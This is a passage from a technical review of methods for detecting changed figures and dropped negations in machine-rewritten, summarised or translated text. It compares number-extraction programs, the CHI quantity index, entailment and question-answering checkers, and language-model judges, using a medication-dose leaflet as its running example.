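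*TabEmbed* (2026) found a similar weakness in Qwen3-Embedding, a recent embedding model. For a condition such as "Revenue greater than 500", the model's similarity scores often had little or no relation to whether a value met the condition. A model trained specifically on tables did better. This is further evidence that training can improve how models handle numbers, although it comes from tables rather than rewritten prose.

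Current translation metrics have improved more clearly. *REBEAL* (2026) planted errors in human translations and found that trained metrics were more robust overall than metrics that count shared words. The most robust metrics handled reversed statements fairly well but had more trouble with swapped names. The test had no separate category for wrong numbers, so it can't show whether newer metrics still have COMET's old weakness.

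*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that the newer metrics XCOMET and MetricX-24 reliably penalised wrongly translated words, while COMET and BLEU did not. None of the metrics tested reliably detected a wrong tense or official title. Like DEMETR, the study compared each translation with an altered copy, which is easier than judging a single translation on its own.

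## Can figures be extracted and compared with the source?

A similarity metric combines every difference between two texts into one score, so a wrong figure can go unnoticed among harmless changes of wording. A program can instead extract the figures from both texts and compare only those. It then lists the figures in the rewritten text that have no match in the source, and a person can check each one.

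The comparison has five steps:

1. Find every quantity in both texts, including dates and numbers written as words.
2. Convert each quantity to a standard form and unit, so that "2.5K" becomes 2,500 and "0.005 g" becomes 5 mg.
3. Attach each quantity to what it measures, such as a dose or a period.
4. For each quantity in the candidate, look for one in the source with the same value, unit and subject.
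5. Flag every quantity that has no match.

The leaflet's sentence, "Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees," contains two quantities, a dose of 5 mg and a period of 24 hours. The table compares the full procedure with a program that only looks for the same numbers.

| Candidate has | Numbers only | All five steps |
|---|---|---|
| "0.005 g in 24 hours" | False alarm | Accepts it correctly |
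| "50 mg in 24 hours" | Flags the error | Flags the error |
| "5 ml in 24 hours" | Misses the error | Flags the error |
| "24 mg in 5 hours" | Misses the error | Flags the error |
| "Give more than 5 mg in 24 hours" | Misses the error | Misses the error |

The program only checks that each figure in the candidate appears in the source, because a summary may leave figures out. An edit or a translation should keep every figure, so for these the program should also search the candidate for each figure in the source, to find any that the model dropped.

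Extraction misses some figures. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026), a program that searched heart-scan reports for fixed patterns of characters found 73% of the values, and 83% of what it found was correct. Language models could read some values that the program missed because of typing errors.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had better results with a program that checks numbers, names and quotations. They ran it on the output of "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Eleven commercial tools each changed or dropped between 2 and 13 of the 56 numbers in the source texts.

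In two samples, 84% and 100% of the program's alarms were correct, and it found 93% and 95% of the changes. But these figures cover names and quotations as well as numbers, and AI systems did all the checking, including one that had written the program. Some of the disputed alarms were exact conversions, such as "twenty years" for "two decades".

The program also did not do the third step. When one tool changed "rest 2–3 days before the event" to "take it easy the day before", the program counted the 2 as preserved because the text mentioned "a second ride" elsewhere.

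### A correct figure attached to the wrong thing

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error in answers to 540 questions about US company filings. One question asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which the filings give as the holding of one firm in the group. The group's total was 2,854,645.

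One study of three models checked each number's value separately from its "binding", which covers the organisation, the thing measured, the period, the unit and the scope (for example, one firm or a whole group). Across the models, 95% to 99% of the numbers had the correct value, but only 80% to 94% also had the correct binding. On questions about group totals, about 91% of the numbers had the correct value, but fewer than half had the correct binding.

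Between 68% and 82% of failed claims had a correct value with a wrong binding. The share is this high partly because Zhu and colleagues also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a binding error. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72%. The models also had to search more than 2,000 documents, which gave them more chances to pick the wrong figure than rewriting one leaflet would.

Checking a figure's binding is much harder than checking its value. Zhu and colleagues relied on the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their accounts, and on detailed rules for other filings, but most texts have neither. Even with the tags and rules, their first scoring program made many mistakes. Correcting them raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate for binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the model's answers had not changed. A financial analyst reviewed the corrected program's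 results and found that about 20% of the reported binding failures were false alarms and about 5% of the passes were wrong.

### HERMAN

Summarisation systems often generate several candidate summaries and return the one with the highest score. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) presents HERMAN, a system that chooses among these candidates based on whether the source article supports their quantities.

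HERMAN is a small neural network that reads an article and its summary, labels each quantity in the summary as verified or unverified, and gives the summary an overall score. To train it, Zhao and colleagues took BBC articles with one-sentence summaries and planted errors in the summaries by replacing each quantity with another of the same type from the same article, such as one date with another. Every false figure occurred somewhere in the article, so the network could not detect errors just by checking whether a figure appeared there.

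However, they labelled all the original summaries as verified, although many contained figures that were not in the article. About 55% of the summaries in the collection had a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set had quantities that also appeared in the article. The network could therefore have learned that a figure found in the article is probably false, which is the opposite of the intended rule.

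HERMAN correctly classified 80% of the test summaries, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence that it learned to verify figures, because the labels were faulty.

Zhao and colleagues also showed three volunteers 37 pairs of summaries that were very similar except for one quantity. For 19 pairs, all three agreed on which summary was more faithful. They preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 and the summarisation system's original choice in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one of those 7, HERMAN had chosen a summary that gave a three-year-old girl's age as six.

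For BART, one of the three systems tested, the summaries HERMAN chose had a slightly higher ROUGE-1 score than BART's own choices (44.8 against 44.6). Always choosing the shortest candidate would have scored 45.4, so HERMAN's higher score does not show that the figures in its summaries were more accurate.

Choosing among candidate summaries also helps only if one of them is correct. In 21 of the trials, at least two volunteers judged the two summaries equally unfaithful.

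### The quantity index in CHI

CHI, the score by Katwe and colleagues, combines separate indexes for names, relations and quantities. To calculate the Quantity Hallucination Index (QHI), a program extracts figures from the source, the reference and the candidate. Two figures match if they satisfy any of the four rules described earlier, one of which allows a difference of 5%.

The program uses the noun phrase paired with each number only to choose between several possible matches. If the source has only one 24, the program may match it to the 24 in "24 mg in 5 hours" even though the source's 24 measures something else.

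The index has five factors:

- **Extractiveness (E):** 3 × the number of figures found in all three texts ÷ the total number of figures in the three texts.
- **Positive hallucination (P):** 2 × the number of figures shared by the reference and the candidate ÷ the total number in those two texts.
- **Over-focus (O):** 2 × the number of figures shared by the source and the candidate ÷ the total number in those two texts.
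- **Negative hallucination (N):** the share of the candidate's figures found in neither of the other texts.
- **Lost focus (L):** the number of reference figures that are missing from the source, plus the number found in all three texts, ÷ the total number in the reference and the candidate.

The first two factors raise the score and the other three lower it:

QHI = (eᴱ + eᴾ) ÷ (eᴱ + eᴾ + eᴼ + eᴺ + eᴸ)

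Suppose all three texts contain the same four figures. Then E, P and O are 1, N is 0 and L is 0.5, so the score is 5.44 ÷ 10.80, or 0.503. If one of the candidate's four figures is wrong, E, P and O fall to 0.75, N rises to 0.25 and L falls to 0.375. The score is then 4.23 ÷ 9.09, or 0.466.

| Figures in the candidate | QHI |
|---|---|
| All four match the source and the reference | 0.503 |
| One of the four is wrong | 0.466 |
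| All four are wrong | 0.298 |
| All four match the reference, but none is in the source | 0.505 |
| All four are in the source, but the reference has four others from the source's eight | 0.336 |

A completely faithful candidate can therefore score 0.336, well below a candidate with a wrong figure. A candidate whose figures are all absent from the source can score slightly higher than a perfect one if the reference contains the same figures. No pass mark would separate faithful candidates from the others. In a text with 20 figures, one wrong figure lowers the score only from 0.503 to 0.496.

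The formula also differs from Katwe and colleagues' definitions of two of its factors. They define over-focus as figures that the candidate takes from the source but the reference omits, and lost focus as reference figures that the candidate omits. But in the formula, a figure that appears in all three texts raises both factors, so a correct figure counts partly against the candidate.

Even with both factors at 0, the score could not exceed 0.64. One of the paper's case studies gives a QHI of 0.95 for a summary with correct figures, but the published formula cannot produce a score that high.

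Katwe and colleagues also planned a test with planted errors. They swapped numbers and reversed relations in reference summaries. They state that a valid metric must rank the corrupted summaries below the others, but they give no scores for the corrupted ones, so it is unclear whether QHI passes.

The paper compares QHI with human ratings of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems. Averaged by system, the correlation was 0.39, which is too low to be statistically significant with only 16 systems. The paper also gives 0.39 as the correlation with average ratings for overall quality, including fluency and relevance. The correlation with ratings for factual consistency alone was 0.07.

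For single summaries, the correlation was 0.08, slightly lower than the 0.095 for a version of ROUGE on sentences with numbers. Most of the summaries had the highest rating for consistency, which makes any metric's correlation hard to measure. But these results provide no evidence that QHI can identify an individual summary with a wrong figure. Someone checking a leaflet would find the list of unmatched figures from the matching step more useful than the score.

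### Tolerances and derived figures

A 5% tolerance is far too wide for years. Five per cent of 2026 is about 101, so "1930" would pass as a match for "2026". CHI has a separate rule for dates, but a match under any of the four rules is enough. If the program also applies the 5% rule to years, a candidate that changes the leaflet's "June 2027" to "June 2028" will pass.

The same tolerance can hide a small change that matters, as with the dose limit of 4.8 mg rounded up to 5 mg. If a leaflet tells parents to call a doctor when a child's temperature is above 38 °C, a rewrite that changes this to 39.5 °C would pass, because the two numbers differ by less than 4%.

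Some programs also allow for differences of scale. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts measurements from papers on solar cells and removes any value it can't find in the paper. It accepts 0.548 volts if the paper has "548", because the paper may use millivolts. When comparing numbers, *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of financial question answering, allows a 1% difference and applies factors such as 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000.

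If a program applies such factors without checking the units, "3 billion" can match "3 million". This is a serious weakness, since most of the wrong conversions by Mistral Small 4 described earlier were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. NumTrace's value check also ignores factors of 1,000, but its binding check then compares the units.

A better rule bases the tolerance on how precisely the candidate gives the figure. If a summary has "2.5 million", the source value should round to 2.5 million, so anything from 2.45 to 2.55 million is acceptable. Zhu and colleagues use a rule like this. Limits, doses and dates should match exactly after any unit conversion.

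Rounding can still hide a real error. In accounts rounded to whole millions, changing 200 to 201 introduces an error of 0.5%, but this is also the smallest difference the accounts can show. *FinVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors planted in financial statements, found that models detected fewer errors when the figures were rounded.

A program that accepts figures derived from the source may also approve wrong ones. The leaflet contains the figures 5 and 24, whose product is 120, so a program that accepts any product of two source figures would accept a limit of 120 mg. The financial articles in the study by Katwe and colleagues have about 11 quantities each. Eleven figures make 55 pairs, and their sums and differences alone produce as many as 110 more values that an invented figure could match by chance.

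It is safer to require a specific calculation, with the source of each input, and have a program repeat it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested systems that check calculations with code by planting errors in recent scientific papers, such as a result in the abstract that differed from the one in the body. In astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors on its own and 91% when it could run code and use other tools.

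The uncertainty ranges of these two results overlap, and GPT-5.5 found 91% in machine learning papers without running code. These tests also looked for contradictions within one paper, but a rewritten text can be consistent and still have different figures from its source.

### What a comparison of figures cannot detect

If a candidate drops "Do not" from the leaflet, both quantities still match the source. They also match if "more than" becomes "less than", unless the program extracts the words that modify a figure, as CQE does. The value check in NumTrace does not compare signs with the reference answer, so an answer that reports a 5% rise as a 5% fall can pass.

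A claim can also describe a quantity without giving a number. Li and Liu's example, "maintained stable debt levels", contains no figure for the program to extract. Katwe and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when a source uses the word "doubled" and a summary gives the resulting figure.

A correct figure can also be part of a false claim about the right subject. In HERMAN's test, an article reported that a UK tax on insurance would rise from 6% to 9.5%. One summary stated that car insurance premiums would increase "by 9%", and another "by 9.5%". All three volunteers considered the second more faithful because 9.5% was in the article. Both were wrong, because 9.5% was the new tax rate, not the size of an increase.

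CHI's relation index could in theory catch some of these errors. It reduces each statement to a subject, a verb and an object, then compares the results using embeddings. Two statements match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85.

This may not detect a missing "not", because a program can lose the negation when it extracts the statement. *The blame game* (2023), a study of social media posts, explains how a program can keep the negation by adding "not" to the verb, as in "(my mother, not give, it)". Katwe and colleagues describe how their program handles passive sentences but not how it handles negation. The program may also fail to extract any statement from the leaflet's sentence, which is an instruction without a stated subject.

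The second reason is that a sentence and its negation often have a similarity above 0.85. In Cao's polar bear example, all nine models gave the negated sentence a similarity between 0.93 and 0.97. In a long sentence about research grants from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" after "may" gave a similarity of 0.96, while a negation gave 0.98.

Those comparisons used whole sentences and embedding models other than CHI's. In a statement of only three parts, "not" may affect the embedding more, so the similarity could be lower. An embedding model retrained on negations, such as the one by Anschütz and colleagues, might also help, but it would probably need a different threshold.

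A simpler solution would be to record whether each statement is negative and compare that directly, as a program does with units. This would catch a change from "not give" to "give". But it could raise a false alarm when "did not reduce pain" becomes "failed to reduce pain", unless the program recognised "failed" as a negation.

### Edits that are meant to change a figure

When a user asks a model to change a figure, a comparison with the original text would flag the new figure as an error and accept any sentence that still had the old one. The program needs a list of the intended changes so that it can look for the new figure in the right places and check that all other figures are unchanged.

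Other statements in a text may depend on a figure. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) tested whether models update these statements when the figure changes. In one example, the number of documents in a dataset changes from 215 to 80. The model has to correct every mention of 215, as well as phrases such as "medium-scale" and "a few hundred items", which no longer fit.

The test has 122 editing tasks on artificial research papers, with 1,907 sentences that depend on a changed fact. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the five models, updated all 1,239 sentences that stated the number. It updated 73% of the sentences that described it less directly, such as "of intermediate scope", and 70% of the sentences with freer wording, such as "neither tiny nor sprawling". Across these two harder groups, the five models scored from 15% to 70%.

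Asking Claude Opus 4.7 for a plan before the edit lowered its score on the harder sentences from 70% to 56%. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left out some of the sentences that needed changing, or made the model too cautious, but did not test these explanations.

Matching can also miss correct updates. Kruthof first scored the updates with a program that looked for the new value or a listed equivalent. It recognised only 30 of Claude Opus 4.7's 325 successful updates to the harder sentences. A language-model judge identified the other 295, and in a small trial its verdicts mostly agreed with those of an independent human rater.

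These papers were artificial, so the rates may differ for real ones. But this type of dependency is common. In a sample of 199 recent papers on language technology, a classifier flagged 37% as having at least one verbal description that depended on a figure.

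## Can entailment and question-answering checks catch a reversed statement?

A program that compares only figures accepts "Give more than 5 mg in 24 hours" because both numbers are still correct. A checker has to compare the meanings of the two texts to detect the missing "Do not". An entailment model does this by classifying whether one text follows from the other. A question-answering check answers the same questions from both texts and compares the answers.

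### How an entailment model checks a summary

An entailment model gives each pair of texts a probability for each of its three labels (follows, contradicts or neither). Most training examples for these models are pairs of single sentences, while a source may have hundreds of sentences. Checkers therefore usually break the task into steps:

1. Split the candidate into sentences or single claims.
2. Split the source into sentences or short passages.
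3. Estimate how likely each claim is to follow from each passage.
4. Keep the highest probability for each claim, since one supporting passage is enough.
5. Average these probabilities to get a score for the whole candidate.

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows why the splitting matters. In its example, the source has four sentences and the summary has three, the last of which is unsupported. When the model compared the whole texts, it gave a probability of 0.91 that the summary followed from the source. When it compared them sentence by sentence, the best scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The average was 0.67, and the 0.04 showed which sentence was unsupported.

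Averaging can still hide an error in a longer text, as it does in BERTScore. If 19 sentences score 0.99 and one reversed sentence scores 0.04, the average is 0.94. The lowest sentence score is better for finding a single reversed instruction, but one mistake by the model is then enough to reject a sound summary.

Keeping only the best match can also hide a contradiction. Suppose a source contains the sentences "The drug did not reduce pain in adults" and "The drug reduced pain in children." The candidate "The drug reduced pain" follows from the sentence about children, so it gets a high score even though it conflicts with the sentence about adults.

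### What the model should conclude about the leaflet

An added or missing "not" affects only a small part of a BERTScore. An entailment model processes both sentences together and classifies the pair, so a single word can change the classification. If its training examples include sentences that differ only in a "not", it can learn that this word changes the answer.

The table shows how some candidates relate logically to the leaflet's sentence, "Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees."

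| Candidate | Relation to the source | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The most you can give in 24 hours is 5 mg, unless a doctor agrees. | Follows | Yes |
| Give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees. | Contradicts | No |
| Give the medicine with food. | Neither | No |
| Do not give more than 50 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees. | Follows | No |

The last row is a problem for this method. A ban on more than 5 mg is also a ban on more than 50 mg, so the candidate follows from the source, and a model with perfect logic would accept it. But a reader of the candidate will assume that 50 mg is allowed, which is ten times the source's limit.

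Running the check in the other direction would catch this error, because a limit of 5 mg does not follow from a limit of 50 mg. This is practical for a translation or an edit, which should keep all of the source's content. A summary omits most of that content, so the reverse check would work only on sentence pairs that a program had already matched. A model trained to flag any changed number may also reject the 50 mg limit, whether or not it follows from the source.

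### FactCC and training on planted errors

One of the first checkers with this kind of training was FactCC, from Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They took sentences from news articles and changed them by rule:

- **Numbers:** the program replaced a number or date with another from the same article, for example $12.6 million with $3.45 million.
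- **Negations:** it added "not" after an auxiliary verb such as "was", or removed an existing negation.
- **Names and pronouns:** it replaced a name with another from the article, or a pronoun such as "his" with "your".
- **Paraphrases:** it translated the sentence into another language and back, to produce rewordings that should count as correct.

This produced about a million examples, half of them false. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT to classify each sentence as consistent or inconsistent with its article. To test it, they labelled 503 sentences written by summarisation models.

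FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct sentences that a checker accepts and the share of false ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. The same model reached only about 52% when trained on ordinary entailment or fact-checking data. Training on planted errors therefore helped a great deal, at least on summaries of the same type of news article.

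The negation rules could not reverse sentences without an auxiliary verb, such as "The medicine stops the pain", and they did not produce antonyms or misplaced negations. Kryściński and colleagues also found that summarisation models of the time made fewer errors with negations than with names, numbers and pronouns. The 74% therefore mostly reflects other errors.

### SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck

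Laban and colleagues tested FactCC and their own checker, SummaC, on six collections of human-labeled summaries. FactCC scored 76% on its own test set but only 58% to 63% on the other five, so it did not generalize well.

SummaC's simpler version follows the five steps above and reached an average of 72.1%. The other version uses all the scores for a summary sentence, not just the best one, and learns from FactCC's examples how to combine them. It reached 74.4%. An entailment model that compared whole documents reached 61.3%, which supports splitting the texts.

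Laban and colleagues also tested whether adding the probability of a contradiction improved accuracy. It lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 74.0% with their best entailment model and raised it by one point or less with two others. The addition may make little difference because a reversed sentence already has a low probability of following from the source, so the checker can reject it without using the contradiction probability. Most errors in these collections were also probably not reversals. A "contradicts" label would still help a person who reviews the alarms, because it separates reversed statements from merely unsupported ones.

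AlignScore, from 2023, uses longer passages of about 350 tokens and much more training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) reports that this data contains 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrasing, and that some of it is faulty. For instance, a program generated "wrong" answers to questions, but some of them were correct.

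They removed such examples, added new ones with altered names and numbers, and trained a successor called LIM-RA on about a tenth as much data. Its average AUC on four groups of tests was 83.1, against 79.6 for AlignScore. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that a checker scores a randomly chosen sound text above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50.

MiniCheck, from 2024, is a smaller and cheaper alternative to a general-purpose language model. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) reports that MiniCheck performs almost as well as GPT-4 and that one version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, ranked highest on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for such checkers. This version can process 32,000 tokens at once, so it can often compare a claim with the whole source. It may not be the best at detecting reversals, though,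 because the overall ranking does not separate the types of error.

### How question-answering checks work

In a question-answering check, a program picks out possible answers in the candidate, such as names and figures, and writes a question for each. A model then answers the questions from the source, and the program compares the model's answers with those in the candidate.

The table shows four questions about the leaflet, with the answers that a careful reader would give.

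| Question | Source | Candidate with "50 mg" | Candidate without "Do not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than how many milligrams? | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| In how many hours? | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Who has to agree? | A doctor | A doctor | A doctor |
| Can a parent give 6 mg without asking a doctor? | No | Yes | Yes |

A "how many" question exposes a changed figure because the figure is the answer. If a rewrite drops "Do not" from an instruction, every name and figure stays the same, so only a yes-or-no question about the instruction exposes the change. A program that builds its questions around names, nouns and figures will rarely generate that question, since "not" is not among the answers it uses.

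It also matters which text the questions are based on. Questions based on the candidate can expose a false or invented figure, but not one that the model left out. QuestEval, an earlier checker that Laban and colleagues describe, therefore generates questions from both texts. In their tests, it reached a balanced accuracy of 69.4%, the best result for a method without an entailment model, but processed only about 23 documents a minute, compared with more than 400 for SummaC.

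### PlainQAFact on planted errors

*PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) applies this approach to plain-language summaries of medical research, which often explain terms that the original abstract does not define. PlainQAFact therefore classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation, and for explanations it also searches medical textbooks and reference articles. Llama 3.1 picks keywords to serve as answers. Other models write the questions, remove any that can't be answered, and find answers in the abstract or the reference material. BERTScore then compares each pair of answers.

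To test PlainQAFact, You and Guo had GPT-4o alter every sentence in two sets of 200 human-written summaries. GPT-4o could change a number, a name or a verb, replace a word with its opposite or a more general one, or add a negation. They also used FareBio, whose summaries were written by seven language models and contain the models' own errors. The table shows the AUC of PlainQAFact and several other checkers.

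| Checker | PlainFact (planted errors) | CELLS (planted errors) | FareBio (models' own errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 99.2 | 99.3 | 75.7 |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 93.8 | 66.1 |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 96.4 | 93.5 | 81.6 |
| AlignScore | 92.5 | 89.6 | 81.0 |
| SummaC | 74.1 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | 66.4 | 86.4 |

PlainQAFact did well on the planted errors, but the test was easy. GPT-4o had altered every sentence in the summaries, which had about 14 sentences each. A checker could miss every negation and still give the altered summary a lower score because of its changed names and numbers. The PlainQAFact paper does not report results for each type of error, so 96.4 is not evidence that PlainQAFact catches reversals.

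Their instructions to GPT-4o include an example that shows why a question-answering check might miss a reversed statement. In the example, "has infected more than 59 million people" is changed to "hasn't infected more than 59 million people". If the question is how many people the virus has infected, the answer is 59 million for both versions. The model that finds the answers is also poorly suited to yes-or-no questions, because it copies its answers from the text.

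Question-answering checks can miss errors even in figures. In one FareBio summary, a model had cut off a range of values and left only "0." at the end. PlainQAFact picked out the word "physicians" as an answer instead of the figures, found the same word in the source and missed the error. When You and Guo examined 324 sentences from FareBio, they attributed 16 of 109 apparent errors to figures that the program had failed to extract properly.

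Using BERTScore to compare answers is another weakness. For this step, You and Guo suggest an entailment model. Comparing the values directly would be safer for numbers.

### True statements reworded with "not"

A checker that rejected every sentence containing "not" would catch all added negations, but it would also reject many faithful sentences. To test for this kind of false alarm, Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o reword summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that were supposed to preserve the meaning. One was to introduce negations, for example by changing "expensive" to "not inexpensive".

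They then scored the original and reworded summaries with six checkers. For most checkers, a program first found the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and passed them to the checker with some surrounding text. The table shows the average scores from five of the checkers on the legal judgments, where 1 is the highest score.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Reworded with negations |
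|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SummaC (best matches) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| SummaC (trained version) | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, a model that rates several aspects of a text's quality, barely changed when the summaries were paraphrased but fell by more than half when they contained negations. Both scores also fell sharply on the stories and the scientific papers. AlignScore's score on the legal texts fell as much for paraphrases as for negations, so it was sensitive there to rewording in general.

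Some of these falls may be correct, even though they look like false alarms. Nobody checked GPT-4o's rewordings by hand, and the example Mujahid and colleagues print contains clear errors. The original stated that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, but the supposedly equivalent version has "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics", which a checker should reject.

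Mujahid and colleagues also used an entailment model to compare each reworded sentence with the original summary. The model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other type of rewording. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o had introduced negations as instructed. But a correct double negation does not contradict the original, so each contradiction label reflects a mistake by either GPT-4o or the entailment model, and the percentages do not show which.

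The fall in MiniCheck's score from 0.84 to 0.40 could therefore mean either that it raises many false alarms at negations, if the rewordings were mostly sound, or that it is good at detecting reversals, if they were mostly wrong. Human labels for a few hundred of the sentences would help settle this. The experiment also contained no deliberate reversals, so it cannot show how many MiniCheck would miss.

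A checker might learn to associate the word "not" with errors if most of the negated sentences in its training data are false. Most sentences in news articles are probably affirmative, so when FactCC's program reversed a sentence, it usually added a negation. Suppose 10 out of 100 original sentences have a negation and the program reverses all 100. Then 90 false sentences have a negation, but only 10 true ones do. A model trained on these 200 sentences could do fairly well by labeling every sentence with a negation as false, without checking the article.

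A balanced test would reveal this shortcut. A checker should accept "The drug did not reduce pain" when the source is "The drug failed to reduce pain" and reject it when the source is "The drug reduced pain". A checker that reacts only to "not" would reject it in both cases.

### Figures that follow from the source

Numbers also cause false alarms. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the source gives the height of a mountain range as about 2,000 ft. AlignScore gave a claim with "2,000 ft" a score of 0.98, a near-certain approval, but gave the same claim without the comma ("2000 ft") a score of 0.02, a near-certain rejection.

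To correct this, they had a language model write new training examples with harmless changes, such as "100" to "one hundred", and harmful ones, such as "100" to "101". LIM-RA gave 0.86 to the claim without the comma. The new examples for names and numbers together raised its average AUC only from 82.3 to 83.1, but that average covers many types of error, so it is weak evidence about figures. Zhang's classifier improved in a similar way after training on unit conversions.

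Some figures also combine information from several parts of the source. If one sentence reports three deaths in January and another reports four in February, a summary with "seven deaths" is correct, but neither sentence supports it alone. A checker that compares one pair of sentences at a time may therefore reject it. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this problem for summary sentences that combine several source sentences.

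Giving the checker longer passages can help if the relevant sentences are close together. In tests by Mujahid and colleagues, AlignScore's average for the original legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when it received two more sentences on either side of each match. The added sentences do not help when the figures are many pages apart, and a higher average is an improvement only if the summaries are correct.

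### Planted errors and natural errors

QuestEval was the worst checker in the table on planted errors but the best on FareBio, where PlainQAFact was the worst. If that pattern is real, planted errors are a poor guide to how well a checker will perform in use.

FareBio is too flawed to settle the matter. It had only 33 summaries labelled as false and 174 labelled as sound, so PlainQAFact's true AUC could be anywhere from about 49 to 82. You and Guo also attributed 52 of the 109 apparent errors they examined to wrong labels. Most importantly, FareBio's annotators accepted any sentence that simplified the source without checking it for mistakes, so a wrong figure or a reversed statement in such a sentence would count as sound.

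Goyal and Durrett (2021) point out in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* that training on planted errors assumes both that the planted errors are useful examples of false summaries and that the original summaries are correct. The second assumption did not hold for HERMAN's training summaries.

Better evidence comes from *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (BN, Shing and colleagues, 2025), which compared planted and natural errors in summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. To plant an error, the researchers left the summary unchanged and had a language model remove one or more facts from the conversation. For example, if it removed every mention of knee pain, the conversation no longer supported "knee pain" in the summary. Medical scribes checked and corrected the 570 altered conversations.

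To test the checkers on natural errors, the researchers had four language models write summaries, and medical experts labelled the mistakes. They then measured how strongly each checker's score correlated with the number of errors.

| Checker | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE (claim extraction and entailment) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| SummaC (best matches) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |
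| QuestEval | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Lists of facts, compared by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Lists of facts, compared by embeddings | 0.42 | 0.37 |

FENICE scored highest on planted errors, but its scores had almost no relationship with natural ones. The methods in the last two rows carried over to natural errors much better. In both, a language model lists the facts in the conversation and in the summary, and a program then looks for facts in the summary that have no match. The results on natural errors are uncertain, with a margin of 0.11 for the version that uses a language model to compare the lists. The difference between the last two methods is therefore meaningless, but their lead over FENICE is probably real.

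The planted errors were all unsupported statements, not changed figures or reversals, so the study does not show which method would catch a lost "not". The version with embeddings may be particularly bad at this, for the same reason as CHI's relation index. It accepts a fact from the summary if the fact's cosine similarity to any fact from the conversation is at least 0.75, and "The patient has a fever" and "The patient has no fever" could easily be that similar.

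## Can a language-model judge be trusted to notice the change?

A language-model judge is usually a general-purpose model prompted with the source, the candidate and a question such as "Does the candidate keep the meaning of the source?" It returns a verdict or a score, often with a short reason. If the candidate drops "Do not" from "Do not give more than 5 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor agrees", a good judge returns "no" and identifies the missing words.

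One prompt can cover figures, negations and unit conversions, and a judge needs no reference. But its answer depends on the wording of the question and on how strictly the model interprets it. Researchers have tried several ways to make the check more reliable:

- **Named errors:** the prompt lists the types of error to look for. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a test with summaries of conversations, the judge decides for each sentence whether it contains a particular error or any error from a list.
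- **Single claims:** a model splits the text into claims, and the judge checks them one at a time.
- **Several judgements:** a program asks the same model more than once, or asks several models, and combines the answers.

### A small change inside a larger rewrite

A judge may notice a changed word when everything else is identical, but miss it when the surrounding text has changed too. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested this in November 2026 with 80 English passages, each with one planted change. Forty changes affected modality, which is how certain or necessary something is ("may" or "will"). Of the rest, 29 affected frequency or quantity words ("often" or "always"), and 11 affected precision ("roughly 1.5 percent" or "exactly 1.5 percent").

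Four models judged each change in three conditions:

- **Alone:** the rest of the passage stayed the same.
- **In a rewrite:** Gemma 4 31B reworded the rest of the passage but copied the altered sentence exactly.
- **With a checklist:** the judge received the same rewrite, plus an instruction to check points such as qualifications, negation, frequency and scope.

The altered sentence made every candidate unfaithful, so every approval was a false approval.

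| Judge | Alone | In a rewrite | In a rewrite, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |

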